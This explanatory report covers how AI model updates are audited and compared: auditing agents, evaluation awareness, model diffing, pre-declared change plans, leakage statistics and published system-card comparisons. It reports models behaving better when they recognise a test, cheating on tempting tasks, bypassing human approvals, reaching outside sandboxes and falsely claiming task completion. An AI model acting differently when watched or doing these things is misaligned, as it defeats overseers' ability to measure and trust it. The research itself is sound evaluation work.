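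Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations of each model it compared, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The agent could rewind a conversation and try something else, or let the model use a real computer cut off from the outside world. The judge scored every transcript on the same several dozen kinds of behaviour, so even a conversation about personal finance got a score for political propaganda. As a result, the scores mean little on their own, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

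| Behaviour of Mythos 5.1 | Compared with Mythos 5 | Compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting claims of permission it can't verify | About the same | Worse |
| Bypassing a required human approval | Better | Slightly worse |
| Trying to reach resources outside its sandbox | Much better | About the same |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Better | Better |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Better | Better |

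Mythos 5.1 follows stated limits better than Opus 5 but is easier to persuade that someone has lifted them. A company that uses the model to approve payments would care more about the second change. Mythos 5.1 is also less warm and less funny than Mythos 5.

Anthropic repeated part of the audit on Fable 5.1, the public version, with the safety filters that pass some requests to older models. This combination scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

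Because the agent responds to the model's answers, it can follow up an odd one, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. However, conversations with two versions soon diverge even from the same scenario, so a fair comparison relies on averaging over thousands of them. The search is also limited because people write most of the scenarios and decide what the judge should score. A judge with no score for odd vocabulary might well miss an out-of-place word such as "goblin".

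Anthropic lists seven blind spots, including very long sessions, groups of models working together, languages other than English and tasks that are impossible without breaking a rule. It also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the assessment. The model's feedback was that the list didn't mention the thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could measure behaviour that rare. Mythos 5 was also the judge and one of the two investigators, so it could have missed the same things in both roles.

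### When the new version is better at spotting the audit

Auditing agents share a problem with fixed tests, which is that a model may recognise them, and this seems to be growing in newer Claude models. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for the share of transcripts in which a model internally treated an audit as a test and let that influence a real choice: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

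A small outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates fell to 53% and 7%. The added line doubled the apparent improvement from 23 percentage points to 46. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

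Developers can make the scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic tried to do in *Petri 2.0* (2026), which also added 70 new ones. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also weaken a signal associated with being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its audit, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a higher rate than Opus 4.5 had shown but still below Sonnet 4.5's. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is uneven because Opus 4.5's score came from an ordinary audit. A fair comparison would weaken the same signal in both versions.

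### Looking inside both models

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models, although some researchers, including Kempf and colleagues, also use the term for comparing answers. As a language model reads, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word. A sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, converts these numbers into a short list of active features. The simplest form of model diffing gives both versions the same text and lists the features whose activity has changed most. Researchers don't have to choose a behaviour to test in advance, but they need the weights of both models and have to interpret the list themselves.

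Anthropic used this method before releasing Opus 4.6, comparing several snapshots from the model's post-training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in honesty tests, and features for scepticism about the supernatural became more active in sycophancy tests. Both changes fitted the aims of the training. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many kinds of tests, for no obvious reason. Anthropic saw nothing particularly concerning. The same analysis of Sonnet 4.5 had shown a dramatic increase in the activity of features for recognising a test. These comparisons show what changed during post-training, but they don't directly compare the finished model with its predecessor.

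A crosscoder handles two models at once. It learns a single list of features for both, and for each feature it learns a direction in each model's activations. The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature:

Share belonging to the new model = new length ÷ (old length + new length)

A score near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a score near 1 means only the new model has it. If the lengths are 0.1 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one, the score is 0.9, and the feature is worth investigating.

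Crosscoders can miss new features, and they can also mistake old features for new ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two causes of the second mistake. In complete shrinkage, the pressure to keep the list of active features short reduces the old model's direction to zero, even though the old model uses the feature. In latent decoupling, both models have the same concept, but the crosscoder represents it with one feature in the new model and a combination of others in the old one. Later crosscoders avoid much of this by keeping only the most active features.

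A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real change. It learns by reconstructing both models' activations as accurately as possible, and common shared features contribute most to that. A small update may affect only a few rare features, which the crosscoder can ignore with little loss of accuracy. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore also trained the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and reserved 80% of the features for this. They also had each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and fed the answers to both models, which made small differences easier to detect.

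They tried this on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts, harmful advice or a secret word. For each model they examined the three features that looked newest. In every case they found features that changed the trained behaviour when turned up or down, which is stronger evidence than a plausible label. This worked even on the secret-word model, which had been trained to conceal the word. Existing crosscoders did worse, but a simpler method based directly on the activation differences did about as well. Kempf and colleagues suggest that inspecting the internals might also have exposed the Gemma model's assumption about its user. But all ten models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers knew what each one had learned. Someone examining a real update would have to recognise the important feature without knowing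 this.

A new release may also have a different internal design from its predecessor, in which case the two models' activations don't correspond. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by giving each model its own set of features alongside a shared set. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Turning the Qwen feature up or down changed how much Qwen censored its answers. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, their design found more of the 102 that belonged to only one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms. They consider this acceptable for safety work, where missing a danger is worse than checking a false alarm.

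Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. That's a reasonable guess, since they found a direction for sycophancy in Llama and transferred it to Qwen. But they started with a known behaviour, and nobody has shown that a reviewer would have picked sycophancy out of a long list of changed features in GPT-4o.

### Deciding what a difference means

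Most updates are meant to change something, so a reviewer has to decide whether each difference a search finds was intended and whether it does harm. The examples in this section would need quite different responses.

| Difference | Intended? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama reasons step by step | Yes | None |
| Distilled Llama rejects harmful ideas more consistently | Apparently not | Check that it doesn't also refuse harmless requests |
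| Gemini preview uses far more tables | Only Google knows | Warn customers whose software expects plain text |
| Edited Llama is readier to justify deception | No | Hold the release |
| Spiritual feature in Opus 4.6 is more active | Unclear | Read the answers in which it is active |

How often a difference occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters. Training the Qwen model on risky financial advice changed it in two obvious ways. Its average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68, and it gave harmful advice on a few prompts. A reviewer who started with the most common differences would have reached the harmful advice last.

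The wording of a description can also mislead. A search for changes in the GPT-4o update might have produced the description "warmer and more encouraging", which a product team could easily have welcomed. Reviewers therefore need to read the answers that a description is based on.

Across the three prompt sets, Pope and colleagues' method produced about 146 confirmed descriptions of the distilled Llama, up to about 7 of which could be false. To save time, their software groups similar descriptions and picks at most eight for a person to read first. That person could miss a serious change found on only one topic if its description is placed in a larger group.

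The developer knows best what it intended, but the team that made the change also has a reason to call its side effects harmless. Outsiders don't have that incentive, but they may not know what the developer intended. Kempf and colleagues could show that Gemini used more tables, but not whether Google wanted it to. Anthropic includes auditing agents and model diffing in its assessments before release, but people still decide what to do with the results. It released Mythos 5.1 even though the audit showed a slight overall regression from Opus 5.

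Once reviewers decide that a difference is harmful, they can write a test for it. They can use the test to measure how common the problem is and to check whether a repair has worked, and they can add it to the fixed set of tests for the next update.

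## Declaring in advance what an update may change

Reviewers could more easily tell an intended change from a side effect if the developer wrote down beforehand what the update should do. In the United States, makers of AI medical devices can already submit such a plan for approval. Usama and Qadir have turned the idea into a statistical test for language models. The test works well for short, definite answers, such as a choice between options, but not yet for ordinary chat.

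### Change plans for medical devices

A company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so one that often retrains its device's software might have to apply for every important update. Since December 2022, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code has allowed a company to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. The device must also be safe and effective without any of those changes.

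The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its guidance for AI devices, recommends that a plan have three parts. The FDA described them in detail in the version it issued in December 2024:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and explains whether software or people will make them.
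- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and deliver it to users. It includes pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The protocol includes something close to a comparative audit, in which the company compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This protects against a slow decline over many updates. The company also checks performance that the change was not supposed to affect. If the new version fails and the company can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

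One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, and release the new version if it raises fewer of them and its sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

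A plan can't take a device beyond its intended use. If the company makes a planned change but doesn't follow the protocol, it will probably need a new application, and selling the device without one can be illegal. Minor changes that don't need permission don't belong in the plan, and for many devices the company only has to record them. The agency will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that companies limit what the automatic updates can do.

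The statute also limits drift from one product to the next. Many companies get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has been changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the agency originally authorised, unless the agency has cleared the changed version in a later application.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under *Article 43*, a change is not a "substantial modification" if the provider predetermined it at the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The American plans also cover updates that engineers make by hand.

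Both rules suit a product with one job, since its developer can list the expected changes. They also depend on someone being able to show whether an update changed only what the developer declared. Usama and Qadir knew of no method that could show this for a language model.

### Measuring changes outside the declared region

In their method, before training the update, the developer declares a region of inputs, called E, where the update may change the model's decisions. E might be all medical questions. The developer can define it with a fixed rule, a numerical score, or a description in words that a chosen language model applies. The developer then publishes a hash of the definition, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone later edits the definition, the code will no longer match.

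After training, the developer gives both versions the same inputs and compares their decisions, such as which option each one picks. Leakage is the rate at which decisions change outside E:

Leakage = changed decisions outside E ÷ all inputs outside E

Suppose a company tests 10,000 requests, of which 2,000 are inside E. The update changes 500 decisions inside E and 160 of the 8,000 outside it. Its leakage is 160 ÷ 8,000, or 2%. The 500 changes inside E aren't included. Nobody has to label the answers as right or wrong, because leakage depends only on whether the decisions changed.

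The developer has to fix E before training. Otherwise, it could wait for the results and define E to include every input whose decision had changed, which would give any update zero leakage. Declaring that E covers all inputs would have the same effect, so a useful result also includes the share of traffic inside E.

Balachandran's DISCERN can also pass updates without labels, but only if the two versions rarely disagree overall. This requirement rules out many useful updates. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, E covered 8.9% of the inputs, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there, or 2.1% of all decisions. With a 1% limit on total disagreement, the update could not have passed without labels even if it had changed nothing outside E.

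### How many inputs the test needs

As with DISCERN, a developer will want to stop as soon as there is enough evidence, but ordinary confidence bounds don't allow this. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% limit. These updates should have passed no more than 5% of the time, but 33% passed when an ordinary bound was recalculated after every five inputs.

They therefore use two tests that remain valid however often the developer checks the results. The one-sided test compares leakage with a limit fixed in advance, using a running score. The score starts at 1, rises slightly with every unchanged decision outside E, and falls sharply with every changed one. The size of each step depends on a guess about the true leakage. With a limit of 2% and a guess of 1%, an unchanged decision raises the score by about 1% and a changed decision halves it. The test takes a weighted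 average of the scores for ten guesses, from zero to just below the limit, and the update passes if this average reaches 20. If the true leakage is at or above the limit, the chance of the average ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

The other test, called a confidence sequence, gives an upper bound on the leakage that is valid at every point during testing. It works for any limit, including one the developer chooses later, but this flexibility requires more data. The table shows how many unlabelled inputs outside E each test typically needs for a 2% limit.

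| True leakage | Confidence sequence | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 451 | 172 |
| 0.5% | 910 | 385 |
| 1% | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 10,350 | 5,310 |

For an update with no leakage, no valid test could need fewer than about 149 inputs on average, so there is little room to improve on the one-sided test. The number of inputs needed rises steeply as the leakage approaches the limit, as in a non-inferiority test.

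Usama and Qadir had recorded E, but not the limit, in their own hashes. To compensate, they made the one-sided test stricter in their experiments, dividing the permitted error rate by 16 to allow for four candidate updates and four possible limits.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir trained several narrow updates, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated some of them on other models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 questions from their field. The policy update used 2,000 news articles to teach the model to file science and technology stories under business. They drew the test inputs from a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in eleven domains.

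They also measured the noise floor, since a comparison can't reliably detect leakage below it. Servers process requests in batches, and regrouping them can slightly alter the numerical results. Regrouping alone changed 0.71% of the unmodified Qwen's decisions and 0.95% of Llama's. Almost all of these decisions had been near-ties between two options.

The updates changed far more than that outside E.

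| Model and update | Intended gain (points) | Leakage | Share of changed decisions inside E | Change in accuracy outside E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 2.2 | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 |
| Qwen, legal | 8.1 | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| Qwen, policy | 82.7 | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| Llama, medical | 1.3 | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
| Llama, legal | 8.8 | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
| Llama, policy | 83.1 | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 |

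Across all updates of these three kinds, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside E. The model was not trained to keep its decisions on other subjects unchanged.

The Qwen medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside E. About 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another. The update would have looked harmless in an ordinary test, because average accuracy outside E rose by 1.1 points.

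Ten fine-tuned models published by other people followed the same pattern. They answered 6–14% of the questions differently from their original models, while average accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. One model adapted for Russian answered 14.1% of questions in English differently.

The policy update leaked so much partly because of a flaw in its training data. The options were always in the same order, with business as C and science and technology as D. The model learned to favor the letter C as well as the rule about news, and 82–84% of the decisions it changed outside E moved to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, which was still far above the noise floor. Looking at where an update leaks can therefore expose a mistake in its training.

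A developer can't solve the problem just by describing E more carefully. When a language model scored how well each question fitted the description of an update, its scores predicted which decisions outside E would change about as well as chance. A trial run with a quarter of the training predicted them well in seven of eight cases. But to keep leakage down to 5% by expanding E alone, the developer would have had to include 19–40% of all traffic, and customers would not learn much from such a broad declaration.

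### Training an update to leave other answers alone

Leakage was strongly correlated with how much the update shifted the model's probabilities on inputs outside E. Usama and Qadir measured this shift with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Across 256 trained variants, the rank correlation between KL divergence and leakage was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the variants in the same order.

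Common precautions, such as training for less time or mixing in the old model's answers to other questions, don't limit this shift directly. For the policy update, every one they tried either left too much leakage or gave up a large part of the intended change. They had more success with anchoring, which adds a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

Training loss = error on the new task + β × average KL divergence from the old model

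The average covers a sample of unlabelled prompts, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old answers. With β = 1, leakage from the medical, legal and policy updates fell to 1.6–3.3% on Qwen and 2.7–5.2% on Llama. None of the six updated models could pass without anchoring, even with a 5% limit, but all six passed after 200 to 1,750 inputs with anchoring at β = 1 or 10. They passed again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on questions held back until the end.

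Leakage remained a problem in larger models. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, it was about 7% for the medical update and 14–15% for the policy update. Anchoring reduced these rates to less than 3% and less than 2%, respectively, while keeping most of the intended gains.

Anchoring has several costs:

- It can weaken the update. On a larger set of medical questions, Qwen gained 2.8 points without anchoring and 1.5 to 2.2 points with it. The much larger policy change survived almost intact.
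- It removes useful side effects too, such as the medical update's small gain in accuracy on other subjects.
- The sample prompts must resemble the traffic the developer wants to protect. Anchoring on general chat did little to protect answers to multiple-choice questions.
- It takes more computing. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights, an ordinary run took less than three minutes, and the anchored version that passed took over 20.

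It also doesn't work for every model. No version of Mistral 7B could reliably pass with a 5% limit.

A company could avoid leakage altogether by keeping both versions and sending only requests inside E to the new one. But software would have to recognise those requests, and the judge model in this study identified only 63–77% of them, which would have lost 10–25% of the intended change. That loss may still be acceptable for a sensitive update if the company already uses a router.

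### Drift over many updates

A series of updates can each have little leakage and still change the model a great deal. Usama and Qadir proved a simple limit on the total. Here each update's leaked share is the number of decisions it changed outside its own E, divided by all inputs, including those inside E:

Total drift outside every declared region ≤ sum of the updates' leaked shares

If the original and final versions give different decisions on some input, at least one update must have changed that decision. If the input is outside every declared region, the change counted as leakage for that update, so the sum includes it. The sum may be too high, because two updates can change the same decision, or a later one can reverse an earlier one.

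For example, if ten updates each cause at most 0.5% drift outside the declared regions, the total drift there can't exceed 5%. A running total like this could stop a developer from splitting a large change into small ones.

Usama and Qadir tested the bound by applying four updates in sequence. Drift reached 19.0% on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama without anchoring, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with it. Adding up the upper bounds from the four tests guaranteed only that the anchored models' drift was below 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the last version directly with the first lowered those limits to 5.2% and 6.8%. These tighter limits are a good reason to keep an old baseline running, as the American device guidance in effect requires.

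With a limit of 5% per update, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates, and the bound then guarantees nothing. A company that makes 200 updates a year would reach that point in about five weeks. The bound also excludes everything inside the declared regions, which together may cover more of the traffic with each update. If the company uses test results to decide which version to build on, it needs fresh test inputs for the next update or a much stricter statistical standard.

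### Why chat is different

The noise floor rises as answers get longer. The table gives the share of answers outside E that changed on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The rows for factual answers and mathematics cover only the medical and policy updates, while the other rows also cover the legal update.

| What the tester compares | Unchanged model, regrouped | Ordinary update | Anchored update |
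|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model favours | 0.7–1.0% | 9.5–30.5% | 1.6–5.2% |
| Written answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.2–0.5% | 9.1–35.2% | 1.6–3.4% |
| Final answer to a mathematics problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Substance of a chat reply | 11.4–21.4% | 40.3–51.3% | 23.3–35.5% |

In a long reply, a tiny numerical difference can change one word, and the model builds the rest of the reply on that word. A developer can't show that an update changed less than 5% of chat replies if the unchanged model's replies already vary more often than that. No update passed on chat, even with a 10% limit. Usama and Qadir also made a tiny random change to the weights, which altered the substance of 23–28% of replies, and some anchored updates altered no more than that.

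The floor would be lower with software that gives identical results however requests are grouped. The chat figures also rely on a language model to judge whether two replies have the same substance, and nobody has compared its judgements with people's.

This limit matters because side effects outside the declared region can be dangerous, as in emergent misalignment, an extreme form of leakage. If an updated model gave harmful answers to 6% of open questions, a count of changed replies might not distinguish this from noise, so someone would still have to grade the answers for harm.

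Chatbots make some simple decisions that a developer could test this way, such as whether to refuse a request. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed 1.4–2.1% of refusal decisions, and regrouping changed 0.3–1.0%. A developer could plausibly declare that an update won't affect refusals and then check. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions made no measurable difference to refusals, so the developer would probably have to include unsafe prompts in the anchoring sample.

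### What a low leakage figure can hide

An average can hide a group of inputs that the update has changed almost completely. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir taught the models 400 false facts, with E limited to statements about the subjects of those facts. The anchored version of this update had leakage of only 5.3% on Qwen, yet it changed about 90% of the answers to a set of related questions about other subjects. Those questions could have been at most about 6% of the inputs outside E, so the average barely reflected the damage. Developers should therefore test important groups separately, such as questions about medical emergencies.

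Leakage also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If an update to a model's medical knowledge also made it better at refusing to help with cyber attacks, the improvement would count as leakage and might block the release. An update that made every medical answer worse would pass if it changed nothing else. The developer still needs graded comparisons, both inside E and for any change outside it that looks important.

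The method suits updates with a narrow purpose, and Usama and Qadir tested it only on single-purpose updates with at most a few thousand training examples. Large product updates are often much broader. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, could affect almost any conversation, so an accurate declaration would probably have put nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic inside E and left almost nothing outside it to test.

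## What companies publish about updates, and what outsiders can check

Customers and regulators rarely see how a company tested an update, so they rely on what it publishes. The main documents are system cards and model cards (Google's name for a similar report), and many compare a new version with an earlier one. Some of these comparisons are detailed and include regressions. However, outsiders usually can't confirm that the model they use is the one the company tested.

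### Three published comparisons

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday model in ChatGPT, with new versions of GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card from the same day, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and with older versions. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's content policy. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't represent ordinary use.

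| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 90.6% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly worse than the June update on self-harm, gore and sexual content. In the self-harm conversations, the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm in an online experiment, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed. It added a filter for sexual content, and further protections against sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18.

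Real use matters more than hard test prompts, so the online experiment is relevant evidence. But OpenAI's explanation gives no figures for it, and a small experiment could easily miss a change in rare, dangerous conversations. OpenAI had also let good results from users outweigh a warning before it launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But this time the warning was a measured regression, and OpenAI published it.

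OpenAI's card calls two scores comparable if the difference between them isn't statistically significant. The failure rate on extremism rose from 5.7% to 9.4%, which OpenAI counts as comparable. This rule is the weak "no detected harm" standard, and because the tables don't give sample sizes, readers can't work out how large a decline the tests might have missed.

The choice of predecessor also matters. The new model did better on self-harm than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, and its regression from the June update is visible only because OpenAI included that update in the comparison. OpenAI's table of health scores, where GPT-5.6 Sol made large gains, lists a single "GPT-5.5 Instant" without identifying the version.

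Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a much shorter card from February, compares the model with its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. It reports five automated safety and tone results only as changes, the largest of which is 0.33 percentage points. Two text safety results, of 0.10 and 0.11 points, appear to be small losses and are labeled "non-egregious". Without the original rates, readers can't tell whether a loss of 0.10 points is trivial or doubles the rate. A footnote still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for tone.

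Google reviewed flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. Manual review is sensible, but a fair comparison would treat both models' flagged answers the same way, since the automated grader probably misjudged some of the old model's answers too.

In April, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6. It announced that the new model was more honest and more resistant to prompt injection, but also more likely to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Anthropic assessed the model as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal". The largest regression was in retrieving information from long texts. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of the card, retrieval accuracy on a text of 256,000 tokens fell from 91.9% to 59.2%, while the score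 on a standard coding benchmark rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. A customer who uses the model to search long contracts might reasonably have preferred the old version.

For catastrophic risk, Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with a different baseline, its stronger model Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi accepts Anthropic's argument that if Mythos did not trigger further restrictions, a weaker model shouldn't either. The next card, for Opus 4.8, also uses both baselines. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 without safeguards did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests but was still far behind Mythos Preview.

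The choice of test cases can favour either version. The Decoder reports that Anthropic acknowledged tailoring the cases in one Opus 4.7 evaluation to Opus 4.6's weaknesses, which skewed the older model's results. OpenAI built its difficult prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, which creates a similar problem, since a new model with different weaknesses would tend to look better on them. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind also used "regression sets" based on popular uses of earlier models, which are closer to what existing customers need.

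Outsiders can't easily compare two models using their published cards. OpenAI and Google both warn that their tests and graders change, so scores in different cards may not be comparable. Published scores can also be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected the health results in its GPT-6 Astra card because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Disclosure has become faster in at least some cases. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but it published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) 24 days later. It published the GPT-5.6 card on the day of the release, and its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October 2026.

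### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 scorecard measures how common such disclosures are. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Its 29 questions for these companies cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. A separate set of four questions applies to seven hosting companies, which serve other developers' models.

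One person scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, linking each score to evidence and using archived pages where documents had changed. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether the scorer had treated similar evidence consistently, but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two people applying the rules would disagree.

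| What the company provides | Companies, of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 |

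The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The totals depend on how much each question counts, so the individual answers are more informative. But those aren't entirely consistent, since the paper gives the number of companies that document behaviour changes as four in one place and three in another. A low score shows only that outsiders couldn't find evidence of certain practices, which the company may still follow internally.

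### The missing link

To connect a safety report with the model in use, an outsider needs to know which snapshot the company tested and be able to confirm that the API serves it. GPT-5 has extensive documentation, but its system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card identifying which snapshot produced the results.

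Anthropic is the only company that says which snapshot it tested. It says it ran the Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released version, though some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Even when the API returns the right model name, customers have to trust Anthropic that the matching weights, prompt and filters produced the answer.

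The same model can also behave differently depending on where it is deployed. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default. Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5 that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses, so a regulator who tests the API may be testing a different product from the one most people use.

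Replicate, one of the hosting companies, provides a firmer link by identifying each model version with a content hash, a code computed from the model's files. It keeps old versions available under their codes, so a tester can record the code with the results and request exactly the same version later.

The customer still has to trust Replicate to compute the code honestly and run the matching files. If a developer keeps its weights secret, outsiders also can't compute the code themselves. The developer could let an auditor compute it on the developer's premises, covering the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. To let outsiders check what runs afterwards, the developer could use trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which software they are running. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cites work evaluating these as a hardware solution. Cryptographic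 proofs could give stronger assurance, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such proof takes several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters.

### How long an audit stays valid

An outside audit can also become outdated when the company changes or withdraws the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how much this matters by repeating an audit after a year. In the audit, language models decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Each run used each of 216 founder profiles 25 times.

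Three of the four models audited in September 2025 could not be audited again in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the host Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Only a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 was still available.

GPT-4.1 still favoured founders from elite universities, but their average advantage fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, which disappeared. The nine effects in the audit had changed significantly as a group (p = 0.005), though no single change was significant after the strictest correction.

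This is moderate evidence that something behind the fixed name had changed. The prompts were identical, and when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite advantage was almost the same as in September 2026. But the 2025 records didn't include the model name returned by the API, and the cause is unknown. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that infrastructure changes can affect outputs even when the model is the same. Other models' results changed a lot over those five weeks. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations under the same name. With only one repeat of each model, Facchini can't tell how much variation is normal.

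Facchini also compared each original model with its successor.

| Original and successor | Elite advantage, original | Elite advantage, successor | Change significant after the strictest correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4-Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | No |

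The models in each of the four pairs differed from each other when Facchini tested the nine effects together. Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day, so the differences in the other pairs may partly reflect other changes during the year between runs.

In the DeepSeek result, the elite advantage among founders who received money fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in the chance of receiving any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A fixed test that compared only the amounts paid to successful founders would have shown an improvement and missed the wider gap in who received money.

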